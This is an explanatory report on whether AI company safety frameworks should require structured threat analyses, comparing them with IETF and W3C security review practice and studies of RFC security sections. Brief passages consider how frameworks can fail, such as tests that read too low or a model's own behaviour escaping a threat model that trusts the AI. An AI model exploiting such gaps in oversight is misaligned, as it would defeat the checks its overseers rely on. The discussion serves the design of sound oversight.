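# Should AI safety frameworks require structured adversarial threat analyses before adoption?

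## What a threat analysis is and what a safety framework is

A threat analysis is a written account of how a design could lead to harm. It covers who might attack the design, what could go wrong without an attack, what the designers have done about these dangers, and what danger remains. Network engineers have long had to write them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes most internet protocols, publishes its specifications as Requests for Comments (RFCs). Every RFC must contain a Security Considerations section, and *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) explains how to write it.

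A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which severe risks it tests its models for and what it does when a model reaches a set level of ability. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023. Twelve had done so by the time METR, the research organisation that first proposed the idea, published its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

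The question is whether these frameworks, and the technical standards now appearing for AI systems, should have to include a threat analysis before adoption. Adoption means that a company puts a framework into force or a standards body approves a specification.

### The vocabulary, with a front door

Suppose a block of flats has a keypad on the front door, and all the residents share one code. The residents' association has a written rule that the caretaker changes the code whenever a resident reports that it has leaked.

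In its threat model, the association states what it assumes an attacker can do, which threats it considers and which it rules out. It might assume a stranger who can loiter on the pavement, watch people's fingers and try a few codes after dark. It might rule out a burglar with a crowbar. Rescorla and Korver treat ruling threats out as half the purpose of a threat model, because nearly every system will give way to an attacker with enough determination and resources. Residents who worry about crowbars can then see that the keypad won't protect them.

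The threat analysis applies that model to the door. Repeated use makes the buttons in the code shiny. If the code has four different digits, the stranger can see which four buttons are worn and has only 24 combinations to try. So the association replaces the buttons every year and fits a hood over the keypad to block the view from the street.

A misuse analysis is a threat analysis of how people could use a system or a rule to do harm. For example, a former tenant who remembers the door code can walk in, even though the door works as its makers intended. People can also misuse the rule for changing the code. A resident with a grudge could report a leaked code every Friday afternoon, so that the neighbours' weekend guests arrive with a code that no longer works.

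A failure analysis covers harm that can happen without a malicious user. The caretaker's monthly check tests whether the keypad beeps instead of whether the latch catches. The code changes only after someone reports a leak, and residents who don't know about a leak won't report it, so the same code stays in use for six years. AI has similar failures, in tests that measure the wrong thing and thresholds that never trigger. The model's own behaviour is another source of failure, one that doors don't have. Internet guidance covers these failures less thoroughly than attacks. Rescorla and Korver write almost entirely about attackers, though they include incorrect implementation among the risks they want authors to disclose.

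Residual risk is the risk that remains once the stated protections are in place. Even with the hood fitted and the buttons replaced, a polite resident will still hold the door for a stranger carrying a parcel. The association probably can't fix that, but it can record the risk so that people know about it.

### How a specification moves through the IETF

Anyone can begin by posting an Internet-Draft, a public working document with no official standing. An IETF working group may then take over the draft. The IETF calls this step adoption, but nothing has taken force yet, so "working-group adoption" is a clearer name. *Handling of Internet-Drafts by IETF Working Groups* (Farrel and Crocker, 2014) describes it as "Adoption, not approval": the draft's authors hand control of the text to the group, the draft need not contain a complete solution, and the group can still drop it. The group revises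 the text until it has rough consensus and then recommends publication. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) sets out the procedure from there. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the approving body, announces a last call of at least two weeks in which anyone may comment, judges the document's technical quality, and decides whether to approve it. The IESG's evaluation usually leads to changes, according to the HTTP Working Group, which is responsible for the web's main protocol. After approval, the specification is published as an RFC. The people who build software and run networks then decide whether to deploy it, and the IETF relies on them to follow its standards voluntarily.

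The timing of a threat analysis limits what it can catch. Internet standards-track specifications have two levels of maturity. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) is a draft replacement for the 1996 rules and was still in progress in June. It usually requires neither an implementation nor operating experience for the entry level, Proposed Standard, though it calls such experience highly desirable. The higher level, Internet Standard, requires at least two independent implementations that work together and are in wide use. So the security section that reviewers read at first approval may be a forecast about a protocol that nobody has yet run at scale. Reviewers still have some power at that point, since the draft rules let the IESG return a document to its authors or working group if the last call raises significant controversy.

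### What a safety framework contains

The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry association of AI developers, describes the standard parts of a framework. A framework names its risk areas, which for most companies are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and help with cyberattacks. For these areas it sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company must have stronger protections. Anthropic's policy, as METR recorded it in December 2025, placed one such threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain and deploy such weapons. The framework also describes how and when the company tests for the threshold, and how it protects against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and misuse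 after release. If a model crosses a threshold and the protections aren't ready, the company commits to a response such as restricting further development or release. The last part covers who checks compliance inside the company, who approves changes to the framework, and whether outsiders have a role.

Actual policies follow this pattern unevenly. All twelve in METR's survey describe protections for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. All twelve address accountability, which METR describes as intentions to set up internal and external oversight, and all provide for later revision. So the company that wrote the framework usually also applies it to its own products and can rewrite it.

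### Two readings of the question

A demand for threat analysis "in" a safety framework could mean two things, and people who argue about it do not always notice which one they mean.

It could mean framework-level analysis, in which somebody examines the framework itself, before it takes effect, for ways it could fail or a clever party could game it. In the block of flats, this means noticing that the rule about the code depends on reports nobody will make. For an AI company, it means asking what happens if the tests read too low, whether a team under deadline pressure can stay below a threshold by choosing an easier test, and whether the company can raise the threshold in the same week that a model crosses it.

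Or it could mean that the framework requires the company to analyse each model before release, which this report calls model-level analysis. The equivalent for the flats is a rule that the caretaker must inspect every new lock before fitting it. The caretaker is now examining the locks rather than the rule, and could inspect them well for years even if the rule had a gap.

The industry's terms describe model-level analysis. The Frontier Model Forum defines a threat modelling exercise as a structured way of tracing the pathways by which a model or system may cause harm. That definition does not cover failures of the framework itself. The threat models from which companies derive their thresholds are part of the framework and exist before any particular model does, but they too describe what a model might do or help someone do. The closest item to framework-level thinking in METR's list is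 a commitment, present in seven of the twelve policies, to run evaluations in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do. This commitment guards against one way a framework can fail, but it does not show whether anyone looked for others.

Internet practice resembles framework-level analysis, in that IETF authors analyse the specification, and a company that builds a web browser on it does not submit the browser to the IESG. But it is a weak precedent for safety frameworks, because they are procedures for people to follow, and the IETF does not seem to make a habit of analysing its own procedures, at least judging by its central rulebook of 1996. The Security Considerations section of that rulebook, Bradner's account of the standards process, reads in full: "Security issues are not discussed in this memo." Yet a standards process can face threats too, such as a vendor packing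 a working group with its employees.

### Four properties that can come apart

The proposed requirement combines four properties. An analysis can have any of them without the rest, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The analysis is mandatory if the framework cannot take force without it. The test is what happens to an author who leaves it out.

A threat analysis is structured if every author has to answer the same questions. Readers can then see which questions an author skipped and compare different companies' answers.

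A threat analysis is adversarial if its writer tries to break the design, assuming that attackers have read the rules and will adapt to them. A long list of general hazards doesn't qualify. For failures that involve no attacker, the writer still tries to break the design by looking for conditions under which a safeguard would do nothing.

A threat analysis is reviewable if someone outside the drafting team can read it and has the authority to send it back. This does not require making it public. The Frontier Model Forum cautions companies that publishing risk assessments can create information hazards, meaning that the details could help malicious readers. A frank account of how to get around a company's safeguards would raise this concern even more.

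The IETF's history shows that a threat analysis can be required without being structured. Rescorla and Korver wrote their guidelines because security sections, although compulsory, had historically been rather weak, and much of what they added was structure, in the form of a list of attacks that every author has to consider. Bradner's one-sentence section shows what can result when only the heading is required. Conversely, a company might pay a team to attack its own safety procedures aggressively, even if no rule required the exercise and no outsider ever saw the results.

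### Where the comparison is weak

A protocol consists of exact rules. A message either has the right field in the right place or it doesn't, so an analyst can use the text to demonstrate an attack. Many independent teams implement the same text, and they have a practical reason to stick to it, since software that strays too far stops working with everyone else's. A safety policy leaves much more to discretion. Competent evaluators could disagree about whether a model "significantly" helps a novice, and the only implementer is the company that chose the word. Someone analysing the policy has to predict how managers will interpret it when a release is late, and that prediction is much less conclusive than a working attack.

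The comparison is closer for technical AI standards. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares internet protocols with protocols for AI agents, chiefly the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools. In both cases a central authority approves a specification, and third parties implement it and may deviate from it. The paper calls the analogy imperfect because internet protocols grew out of publicly funded research over decades, while companies built the agent protocols in months. The AI models that use those protocols also change every few months, which makes the residual risk harder to predict than it was for the internet. If the analogy is imperfect even between protocols, evidence from protocols should count for still less when applied to a company's policy.

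One difference between protocols and safety frameworks weakens the case for the proposal. Bucknall and colleagues want security considered early because a flaw in a widely used protocol is so hard to remove. Thousands of separate parties have to change their software, and few gain much by moving first. A company, however, can amend its safety framework as soon as its own decision-makers agree, so an error is easy to correct once found. The case for analysis before adoption therefore has to rest mainly on the harm that could occur while a faulty framework is in force, and on the chance that nobody finds the fault before that harm occurs.

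## What the internet's standards bodies require authors to write

In March 1990 Joyce Reynolds and Jon Postel published RFC 1060, a catalogue of the numbers that identify internet protocols. Its security section is a single sentence saying that the memo does not discuss security.

Postel's *Instructions to RFC Authors* (1993) requires authors to discuss, near the end of every RFC, the security considerations of the protocol or procedure it is about. The rule is a single sentence, and Postel did not specify what the discussion should cover or who would judge it. In the instructions' own security section, he wrote that they raise no security issues and referred the reader to section 6, which is about introductions, although the security rule is in section 8. The sample memo he printed at the back to show the formatting, an April Fools' joke about sending internet traffic by bird, does address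 a security risk. It recommends encryption when the birds fly in a "tactical environment".

The rule required so little that Bradner satisfied it with a single sentence in 1996. It dates from the 1993 instructions, which an early draft by Rescorla cites, but Rescorla and Korver cite a 1997 reissue as its source.

The first attempt to improve matters followed a security workshop that the Internet Architecture Board, the IETF's committee on long-range technical direction, held in early 1997. Atkinson (1997) edited the results into a draft with the title that Rescorla and Korver's guidelines later took. Under the draft, a security section should leave readers understanding the threats, the ways of reducing them and the residual risk. The draft was unfinished. Its bracketed notes include a request for an outline of the security section and a complaint that part of the text "seems mis-organised",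 and the entry for the principle of least privilege reads "TBD". Finished guidance took six more years and took a narrower view of threats. Atkinson's definition of a threat includes accidents, whereas Rescorla and Korver define a threat model by what an attacker can do.

### What RFC 3552 asks for

Rescorla and Korver's guidelines, published as RFC 3552, require authors to describe which attacks are out of scope and why, which attacks in scope would succeed, and which attacks in scope the protocol stops. The demand to list attacks that would succeed is the unusual one, because it makes authors put the weaknesses of their own design in writing. Authors must consider at least these attacks:

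- Eavesdropping, in which the attacker reads messages in transit.
- Replay, in which the attacker records a message and sends it again. An attacker could make a stock trade happen twice this way without being able to read the order.
- Message insertion, in which the attacker forges a new message.
- Message deletion, in which the attacker removes a message before it arrives.
- Message modification. For instance, an attacker waits for a victim to order goods and changes the delivery address, leaving the victim's card number in place.
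- Man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker poses to each party as the other.

They must also identify possible denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable to its legitimate users.

If the protocol checks who its users are, authors must document the assumptions the check depends on. Rescorla and Korver give a model paragraph about Unix passwords, in which they write that the login is secure only as far as passwords are hard to guess or obtain, and that forcing a delay between guesses works only "to the extent that attackers are impatient". Authors who tell people to run the protocol over another secure protocol must specify which protections they expect the other one to provide. The analysis must also consider use across the global internet without firewalls, if only to explain why that case is out of scope.

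The guidelines are less strict about the risks that remain. Authors "should" describe the residual risk, such as a flaw in a related protocol, an incorrect implementation or a cipher with too short a key. They "should" also discuss what could happen if people use the protocol for a purpose that doesn't suit it. RFC 3552 puts its strict requirements in capitals, but both of these are in lower case, so they are advice. Most of the worry about AI models concerns misuse and failure, so anyone who copies RFC 3552 for AI would need to make these items compulsory.

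### The attacker who runs the post office

Rescorla and Korver assume that the attacker has nearly complete control of the network but that the computers at both ends have not been compromised. This attacker is roughly like someone who runs the post office that two correspondents use. Such a person could open, burn or alter any letter, or write a new one in the sender's name, but couldn't get into either correspondent's house to read over their shoulder.

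They also describe weaker attackers, such as one who can only listen or one who can send forged messages but can't see the replies. These attackers matter because more people can carry out their attacks. But application designers must not assume that every attacker is this weak.

Rescorla and Korver trust the endpoints because protecting against a compromised one is "extraordinarily difficult", though a good design can limit the damage. They make an exception for systems such as certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, because one break-in there could compromise many other systems.

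Arkko and Farrell (2021), in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread [sic] model*, wanted to widen the threat model in RFC 3552. They argued that an endpoint can be compromised or malicious, or its interests may differ from those of its user. For example, a phone app that sends its owner's address book to an advertiser over an encrypted connection harms the owner, even though no attacker on the network gets anything. No working group ever backed their draft. They last revised it in February 2021, and it expired that August, as drafts do after six months without a new version. Expiry isn't a rejection of the argument, but the official threat model is still the one from 2003. The IETF added to the guidance in 2023, but only on the temporary identification numbers that protocols use.

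A safety framework that borrowed this attacker unchanged would guard against outsiders and take the company and its AI model on trust.

### Two worked examples

Rescorla and Korver try out their advice on SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers. The original specification had no security section. Its replacement, RFC 2821, had a detailed one, which they reprint with comments and extend.

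The section in RFC 2821 acknowledged that a fairly casual user can connect to a mail server and create a message that seems to come from somebody else, and that real protection needs digital signatures on the message itself. It also covered leaks, such as when a server reveals who received blind copies by copying the full list of recipients into the header. Rescorla and Korver doubt one of the countermeasures, switching off the command that confirms whether an address exists, because an attacker can often find out by starting to send mail to that address.

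They then add what they think is missing. An eavesdropper can read the text of a message, an attacker can impersonate the receiving server, and users have to trust every server that relays their mail. Encrypting the connection between two servers protects mail only between those servers, and an active attacker may be able to force them back to plain text unless their settings are very strict. Encrypting the message itself protects it the whole way, but an attacker can still replay it or see who is writing to whom. Neither kind of encryption prevents someone from filling a server's disk with mail.

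Their new passage on spam is effectively a misuse analysis. Spammers use SMTP as its designers intended, and the protocol can't separate spam from other mail because the distinction is "almost entirely social". It is unclear, for example, whether an advertisement from a shop where you once bought something is spam. Servers can block known spammers and refuse to relay mail for strangers, but they can't refuse mail from everyone who hasn't proved their identity, because most senders haven't. A company deciding what its AI model may explain about poisons has much the same problem, since a pharmacology student and a poisoner can type the same question.

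Rescorla and Korver wrote their example when spam was already common. It shows that a security section can hold a useful analysis of email, but not that SMTP's designers would have foreseen spam if they had been required to write one.

The other example is VRRP, a protocol that lets a spare router take over when the main one fails. Its designers had included authentication to keep attackers from seizing the main router's role. Rescorla and Korver conclude that authentication is a bad idea here. They point out that it prevents little, because an attacker on the local network can redirect traffic in other ways. And if an administrator types different passwords into two routers, each will reject the other's messages and both will try to act as the main router.

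This failure analysis is a reason against including a safeguard. The same guidelines warn authors that the IESG will not generally approve a standards-track protocol without strong authentication. A reviewer who treated that warning as a checklist would have insisted on the feature that Rescorla and Korver wanted to drop. When an AI company or a regulator adopts a list of safeguards, somebody has to be free to argue that an item on it does harm.

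### Who can stop a document

The security directorate reviews documents on behalf of the IESG members responsible for security. Its reviewers can't block a document. Their reports carry a standard notice that authors should treat the comments like any other last call comments.

When a document comes up for approval, an IESG member can block it by entering a position called a DISCUSS, which holds the document until its authors deal with named problems. A DISCUSS can mean that the member "cannot in good conscience" send the document forward, according to BTW Media's *The IESG DISCUSS that can stop a standard*. Members can object only on certain grounds. *DISCUSS Criteria* (Nottingham, 2023), a draft write-up of the criteria, includes a section on what does not justify a DISCUSS.

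Some objections are about what words mean. Deb Cooley entered a DISCUSS on a draft about small devices, asking for a definition of "keeping secrets shielded" and a precise statement of what "secure enclave functionality" was. An AI company whose threshold depends on whether a model "significantly" helps a novice could expect a similar request from a reviewer able to enter a DISCUSS.

Other objections lead to new text. In January 2021 Roman Danyliw, then one of the IESG's security directors, entered a DISCUSS on a document about the security of networks that guarantee delivery times. The authors added passages on trade-offs and on the use of dummy traffic. Danyliw then cleared the objection because the document was informational and not a standard, though he remarked that the dummy-traffic text was still "a bit underspecified". A director who can block a document can therefore still use judgement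 about how good its text must be.

A draft can reach the IESG without visibly covering the attacks on the mandatory list. In March 2026, Lonvick (2026) reviewed a draft by Pauly, Damjanovic and Rosomakho (2026) on how computers learn which proxy servers to use. Lonvick asked for a threat model and could not see what prevented a man-in-the-middle attack or an attack that exhausts a server's resources, both of which RFC 3552 has required authors to address since 2003. Lonvick admitted to not knowing the subject and said he might have missed the answer. By early April, the draft had enough IESG positions to pass, although the IESG still wanted a revised version.

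The working group for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, adds further scrutiny by consulting a panel of specialists in mathematical proof.

### One complaint and what became of it

*Guidelines for Considering Operations and Management in IETF Specifications* (Claise, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) is replacing a 2009 guide to designing protocols that people can run and manage. The security section of Claise's December 2025 version stated that the document introduced no new security concerns, but then raised several. Opening a device to remote management gives attackers a way in, a public description of a protocol's settings may help them manipulate the protocol, and they could set off so many security alerts that the alert system becomes the weak point.

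McCall (2026) pointed out the contradiction on 4 March in a review for the security directorate, *Early Review of draft-ietf-opsawg-rfc5706bis-03*. McCall suggested moving the concerns to section 5.8, which covers security management, and leaving a pointer in their place, but added that the moved text would need more work and discussion. McCall also objected to rhetorical questions in section 5.8, such as whether a system should notify operators of every event, and argued that if designers ought to consider these things, the text should include an instruction to do so.

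Claise and the other authors published a new version within two weeks, in March 2026. They turned the questions that McCall had quoted into instructions to designers and cut the security section to two sentences, which still claim that there are no new concerns. They did not move the three warnings to section 5.8, which kept only its earlier, more general advice to consider the threats that management operations may introduce. In September they added the pointer to section 5.8 that McCall had proposed, but that section still lacks the warnings.

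The review led the authors to remove a contradiction, but they did it by cutting the threats instead of the claim that there were none. The change made the document consistent but arguably left it worse as a threat analysis, and McCall had no power to insist on anything better. One case can't show how often this happens, and only measurement across many documents could show whether the mandate improves protocols.

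### The W3C's five questions

Working groups at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, answer a self-review questionnaire on security and privacy, and their specifications should include a section on each. Specialists from other W3C groups then review the specification for security, privacy, accessibility and use in different languages, a process the W3C calls horizontal review. According to W3C's Simone Onofri (2026), the specialists recommend changes, but the group that wrote the specification decides what to do about each threat and which ones to accept.

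W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), which appeared in drafts in January and June, organises this work around five questions. One of its examples is a web feature that lets a shopper confirm a payment:

1. What is being specified? The feature shows the shopper a payment of 10 dollars and produces cryptographic evidence that the shopper approved it.
2. Who may use it or be affected by it? Shoppers, merchants and banks use it, and the group should also look for people who never use it but bear some of its costs.
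3. What can go wrong, and what harms may result? A merchant might show the shopper 10 dollars and later claim approval for 100.
4. How does the specification respond, and where? The group might require the evidence to include the amount on the screen, and should point to the exact passage that requires it.
5. Is the analysis good enough for the current stage? An early draft needs less detail than a finished standard.

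The guide covers more than RFC 3552. It includes abuse of features that work as intended, and harm that reaches people through the system as well as attacks on it. Under the guide, groups should also test their own assumptions by working out what happens if browsers or regulators don't behave as assumed. They should analyse the specification twice, once as if programmers implement it perfectly and once with the bugs that programmers commonly make, which covers much of what a failure analysis needs.

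The W3C's approach is somewhat less structured than the IETF's. An IETF reviewer can check a draft against a fixed list of attacks, as Lonvick did. A W3C group may choose its own method as long as it names it, and the guide favours a short selection of important threats over a huge table that nobody reads. A short selection is easier to use, but an author can also leave out an awkward threat without anyone noticing. The guide is also only advice. The W3C's Security Interest Group endorses it, but the W3C itself and its members have not.

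The guide's editors disagree with the Frontier Model Forum about secrecy and favour publishing threat analyses. They answer the fear that a published analysis will teach attackers by quoting the line "Attackers simply ignore your threat model". This is plausible for web features, which anyone can take apart in a browser, but less reassuring for an analysis of how someone might get weapons advice out of an AI model.

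### Can an analysis stay true?

In March 2026, Manu Sporny, the founder of Digital Bazaar, was preparing several specifications for horizontal review at the W3C. He asked on its security and privacy mailing lists whether a single threat model could replace the separate security and privacy sections. He thought the worst outcome would be having to write all three. His question led to an argument about how long a threat analysis lasts.

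Tom Jones (2026) disliked the whole arrangement. To Jones, requiring an analysis as part of the standard seemed to assume that people can settle what the threats are when they write the specification, which Jones called "demonstrably false". Jones wanted someone to redo the analysis, preferably every year, and attach it to the standard without reopening the standard itself. Jones's example was WebAuthn, the W3C standard for logging in with cryptographic keys. Its second version became final in April 2021, and its third was still unfinished in 2026. Jones complained that in the meantime developers can't easily find out about defects in the older version.

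Sporny (2026) replied that nobody had claimed to have the final word. Sporny argued that working groups can already update a published specification through a maintenance process, and that a separate document would add more procedure, so people would not update it at all. Joe Andrieu, whose firm Legendary Requirements supplied one of the guide's editors, told Jones that a threat model is closer to "self-disclosure", a record of what a specification's authors understood about threats when they wrote it. Andrieu thought no threat model can be complete, because somebody has to decide what it covers. But Andrieu liked the idea of later updates and proposed a registry, a public list to which people could add threats and responses after the working group has finished.

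Onofri favoured a separate note, which is easier to change than a finished standard, with the security section summarising what the group did about each threat. Onofri acknowledged that someone would have to keep the two consistent without overloading the working groups. Onofri cited the Vibration API, which lets a website make a phone buzz, as evidence that threats emerge late. People abused it repeatedly after its release, and its specification is now being revised again.

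All four accept that an analysis goes out of date, but they disagree about where to put the updates. Sporny's objection is the hardest to answer, because an analysis in its own document is easier to change but also easier to neglect. Andrieu's description is also useful for AI companies. If an analysis discloses what its authors knew on a given day, outsiders can fairly ask whether the authors left out something they knew, but can't fairly blame them for missing a threat that nobody had thought of.

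### A second compulsory section

The IETF is also preparing to require an Operational Considerations section. Under the draft by Claise and colleagues, every new IETF specification that defines a protocol or describes its use would have to include a section on how people will deploy, run and manage the protocol. An earlier plan covered only standards-track documents, according to slides from an IETF meeting. Eggert (2026), in *Early Review of draft-ietf-opsawg-rfc5706bis-01*, judged the draft "Not ready" in January, and it was before the IESG in October.

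Much of the new section would cover failures that involve no attacker, such as misconfiguration, overload and conflicts with existing equipment. The draft also handles empty sections better than Postel's rule did, because authors who find nothing to report must include a fixed sentence saying so and briefly explain why. The explanation can still be lazy, but it gives reviewers a stated reason to challenge. Documents about process and policy are exempt, so the IETF would still not require this analysis for the kind of document that a safety framework most resembles.

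Claise and colleagues acknowledge that foresight has limits. Their example is flap damping, a feature of the protocol that networks use to tell each other which routes are available. Damping was meant to make routers temporarily ignore routes that "flap", or appear and disappear rapidly. Once networks used it at scale, routers sometimes treated the ordinary search for a new path as flapping, ignored good routes and lost contact with parts of the internet. Many operators left the feature off. Claise and colleagues concede that little anyone could have written at design time would have changed this. They tell working groups to expect to revisit their analysis as experience accumulates, but they set no date for doing so.

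## Measurements of whether required threat analysis improves the work

Every RFC since 1969 is public, so anyone can check whether authors wrote more about security once they had to. It is much harder to check whether their protocols became safer, so researchers have settled for things they can count. Some count words in documents, which can show whether a requirement changes what authors write. Others count the threats people find when they analyse a system, which can show how many they catch and miss using a structured method.

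### Six measurements of 8,437 documents

Whitaker, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Thou Shalt Discuss Security*, analysed 8,437 RFCs from the 49 years up to August 2018. They compared RFCs from before Postel's 1993 mandate with those from the decade after it, and then compared that decade with the years after Rescorla and Korver's guidelines of 2003. They took six measurements:

- whether the RFC has a Security Considerations section
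- how long the section is
- how many of ten topics from the 2003 guidelines the section touches on, judged by keywords
- how many words the whole RFC devotes to security, wherever they appear
- what share of the RFC's security paragraphs are in the section
- what share of the section's paragraphs are really about security

A text search can find the security section, its length and its keywords. The other measurements depend on knowing which of more than 127,000 paragraphs are about security, so Whitaker and his co-authors trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. They gave it the paragraphs from security sections as examples of security text and all the others as examples of ordinary text. They knew that some of these labels were wrong, since authors also discuss security in other sections, but expected the large number of examples to compensate for the errors.

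To test the classifier, two of the authors labelled 1,100 random paragraphs by hand, and a third settled disagreements. The classifier matched their labels 82% of the time, but a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 78%, because that share of the usable test paragraphs had nothing to do with security. Only 59% of the paragraphs the classifier flagged were about security, and it missed 44% of all the paragraphs that were. Its vocabulary also came from security sections, which hardly existed before 1990, so it may overlook earlier discussions that used older terms and exaggerate the growth in security discussion since then.

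These are the averages that Whitaker and colleagues found:

| Measurement | Before the mandate | Mandate to guidelines | After the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFCs with a security section | 27% | 94% | 99% |
| Words in the section | 39 | 170 | 324 |
| Topics covered, out of ten | 0.09 | 0.68 | 1.3 |
| Words about security in the whole RFC | 319 | 952 | 1,277 |
| Security paragraphs that are in the section | 24% | 29% | 33% |
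| Section paragraphs that are about security | 88% | 85% | 83% |

Cohen's d measures the size of each change as the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the documents. On the study's scale, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 2 is huge. After the mandate, the change was 1.89 for having a section at all, 0.69 for topics, 0.51 for the section's length and 0.47 for security text in the whole RFC. The changes after the guidelines were smaller, at 0.31, 0.44, 0.37 and 0.18 in the same order. The measures in the last two rows of the table barely changed in either period.

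The share of RFCs with a security section rose from zero to over 90% within a single year. This is the largest of these numbers, but it is the weakest evidence for the mandate because the rise happened before the mandate came out. Postel may have written down what authors were already doing, or authors may have heard that the rule was coming. The sections grew longer and broader only after the mandate, which is better evidence that it had some effect.

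Even so, the gains started from almost nothing, and after ten years of the mandate and fifteen of the guidelines, the average section contained keywords from just over a tenth of the topics. Because the topics came from the guidelines, an author could raise a section's score by using their vocabulary without analysing anything. Longer sections also tended to contain a larger share of text that wasn't about security.

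A bigger problem is that Whitaker and colleagues did not compare the IETF with a similar body that had no mandate. Between 1993 and 2003 the internet changed from a research network into a place where people shop and bank, so authors would surely have written more about security without any rule. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of a rule from a general rise in concern. The abstract's claim that the mandate "created a significant effect" is stronger than this design can support.

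### When authors write the section, and what it can miss

Whitaker and colleagues also traced 125,946 draft versions of 33,706 proposed documents to see when the security text appears. In about half of the proposals, it was there in the first version and changed little. In the rest, its length and number of topics rose sharply as the document neared completion. They suspect that some authors were conforming to the IETF's expectations, and that some may have added filler to reach the usual length.

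The timing matters because the best argument for a compulsory analysis is that it makes people think about threats while they can still change the design. A section written in the last few drafts comes too late to influence much of the design. But authors can't analyse a feature before they have invented it, so Whitaker and his co-authors don't accuse those who write the section late of failing to take security seriously.

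The drafts that became RFCs had longer security sections from the start than those that didn't. According to the paper, this is because well-developed drafts have more of everything, so the difference may not mean that reviewers were filtering out poor analyses.

The measurements reveal little about a particular document, as the case of RFC 8342 shows. This standard describes how network devices store their settings, and its 115-word security section stated that the design had no security impact. Other researchers found in 2018 that the standard failed to specify who should clear out expired rules, which made a denial-of-service attack possible. The section never mentioned denial of service, though the guidelines had for 15 years required authors to consider it.

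The section was of ordinary length, in the 51st percentile, and the RFC was in the 61st percentile for security text overall. Its topic score was zero, but that was barely a warning sign, because covering a single topic was enough to reach the 53rd percentile. Anyone checking AI companies' safety frameworks by length or headings would pass a document like this one.

Whitaker and colleagues acknowledge that longer security sections do not necessarily make products safer, and they think it would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to find out whether better ones do. They still want every standards body to require a security section, partly for the benefit of outsiders. Researchers who examined the login protocol for 5G phones had to read hundreds of pages to work out what it was supposed to protect, and they counted a short description of those goals as a substantial contribution. A labelled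 section would have saved them that work even if its analysis had been mediocre.

### Whether authors and programmers respond to threats

If authors treat the section as a real threat analysis, its contents should change when the threats do. McFadden and Mills (2020), in *Textual Analysis Methodology for Security Considerations Sections*, counted the words in security sections from 2003 to 2019 to see whether authors changed their language after major security incidents. They found no significant rewording. "Security", "attack", "message" and "information" were among the ten most common words in all four of the years they list. In their slides, *Analyzing Security Considerations*, Mills and McFadden (2020) ask whether this is counter-intuitive, given how much the threats had changed.

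Lists of common words are a crude measure of whether an analysis is new, because an author can describe a completely new attack using "attack", "message" and "server". The list for 2019 also includes "xmpp-grid", the name of a single protocol, so one or two wordy documents can evidently push a term into the top ten. McFadden and Mills call their results only indicative, and their draft has expired. Their more promising idea was to count how often sections cite other RFCs, to find authors who point to somebody else's analysis and pay "lip service" to their own.

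In *Investigating Potential Security Vulnerability Manifestation*, Lewis (2021), of the security firm NCC Group, used databases of the links between almost 8,900 RFCs to study how RFCs prescribe security. Lewis calls their security requirements arguably inconsistent and suggests that this may help explain how flaws arise in designs and then in software.

An attack can also be deducible from a specification for years without anyone pointing it out. *Our Latest Black Hat Asia Talk*, from the security company DREAM, describes an exercise with the specification of Kerberos, a protocol for logging in to office networks. The company's researchers asked whether a careful reader who had never heard of Kerberoasting, a well-known way of stealing passwords, could work out the attack from the text. They concluded that the reader could, and got the same result for a second known attack. Unlike the specification's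 original authors, however, the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

A good analysis also has no effect until somebody acts on it. The specification for QUIC, a newer protocol that carries much of the web's traffic, describes a series of attacks and suggests defences. In *A Quic(k) Security Overview*, Tatschner, Peters and colleagues (2023) searched the code and public discussions of 13 QUIC implementations for signs that programmers had dealt with ten of these attacks.

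All 13 limited how many streams of data one user could open and had some protection against amplification, in which an attacker gets a server to flood a victim with traffic. Only six addressed attacks that force a connection back to an older version of the protocol. Only three addressed Slowloris, in which an attacker ties up a server by holding many connections open, and one addressed attacks that exhaust memory by sending data in fragments. None let applications disguise the length of their messages, which can reveal something about the contents.

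Three projects had a defence against optimistic acknowledgement, in which a receiver confirms packets that haven't arrived so that the sender speeds up and clogs the network. Engineers already knew both the attack and the remedy from TCP, the older protocol that QUIC is meant to improve on. TCP's developers had left the remedy out because it slowed connections down.

Tatschner and colleagues blame the number of optional items in the specification. This can't be the whole explanation, since the specification uses the same word, "SHOULD", for the defences against amplification, Slowloris and fragmentation, yet 13 projects had adopted the first, three the second and one the third. Programmers seem to have judged for themselves which threats were worth the effort. The search for defences was manual, so it could miss one that nobody had described in obvious terms. It also showed only that programmers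 knew about a problem, not whether their solution worked. The paper gives an "emphatic yes" to the question of whether the QUIC ecosystem is insecure, but leaves open whether the missing defences affect security in practice.

The equivalent at an AI company would be if it correctly wrote in its framework that its tests may give results that are too low, but the team running the tests changed nothing. Requiring a written analysis wouldn't prevent this. Someone would also have to check later what the company did about each item.

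### What people find when they look

Experiments with people avoid some of these problems, because the experimenters decide in advance which threats are real. Most of the studies here use STRIDE, a method from Microsoft. The analyst draws a diagram of the system, showing its users, programs and stores of data and the flows between them, and then checks each part against up to six kinds of threat, whose initials give the method its name. On a newspaper's website, they could look like this:

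- Spoofing: a stranger logs in as a journalist.
- Tampering: someone alters an article.
- Repudiation: an advertiser denies having ordered an advertisement.
- Information disclosure: subscribers' details leak.
- Denial of service: an attacker knocks the site offline on election night.
- Elevation of privilege: a reader gains an editor's powers.

For each combination of part and threat, a catalogue lists specific attacks to consider. The analyst discards those that don't apply and writes up the rest.

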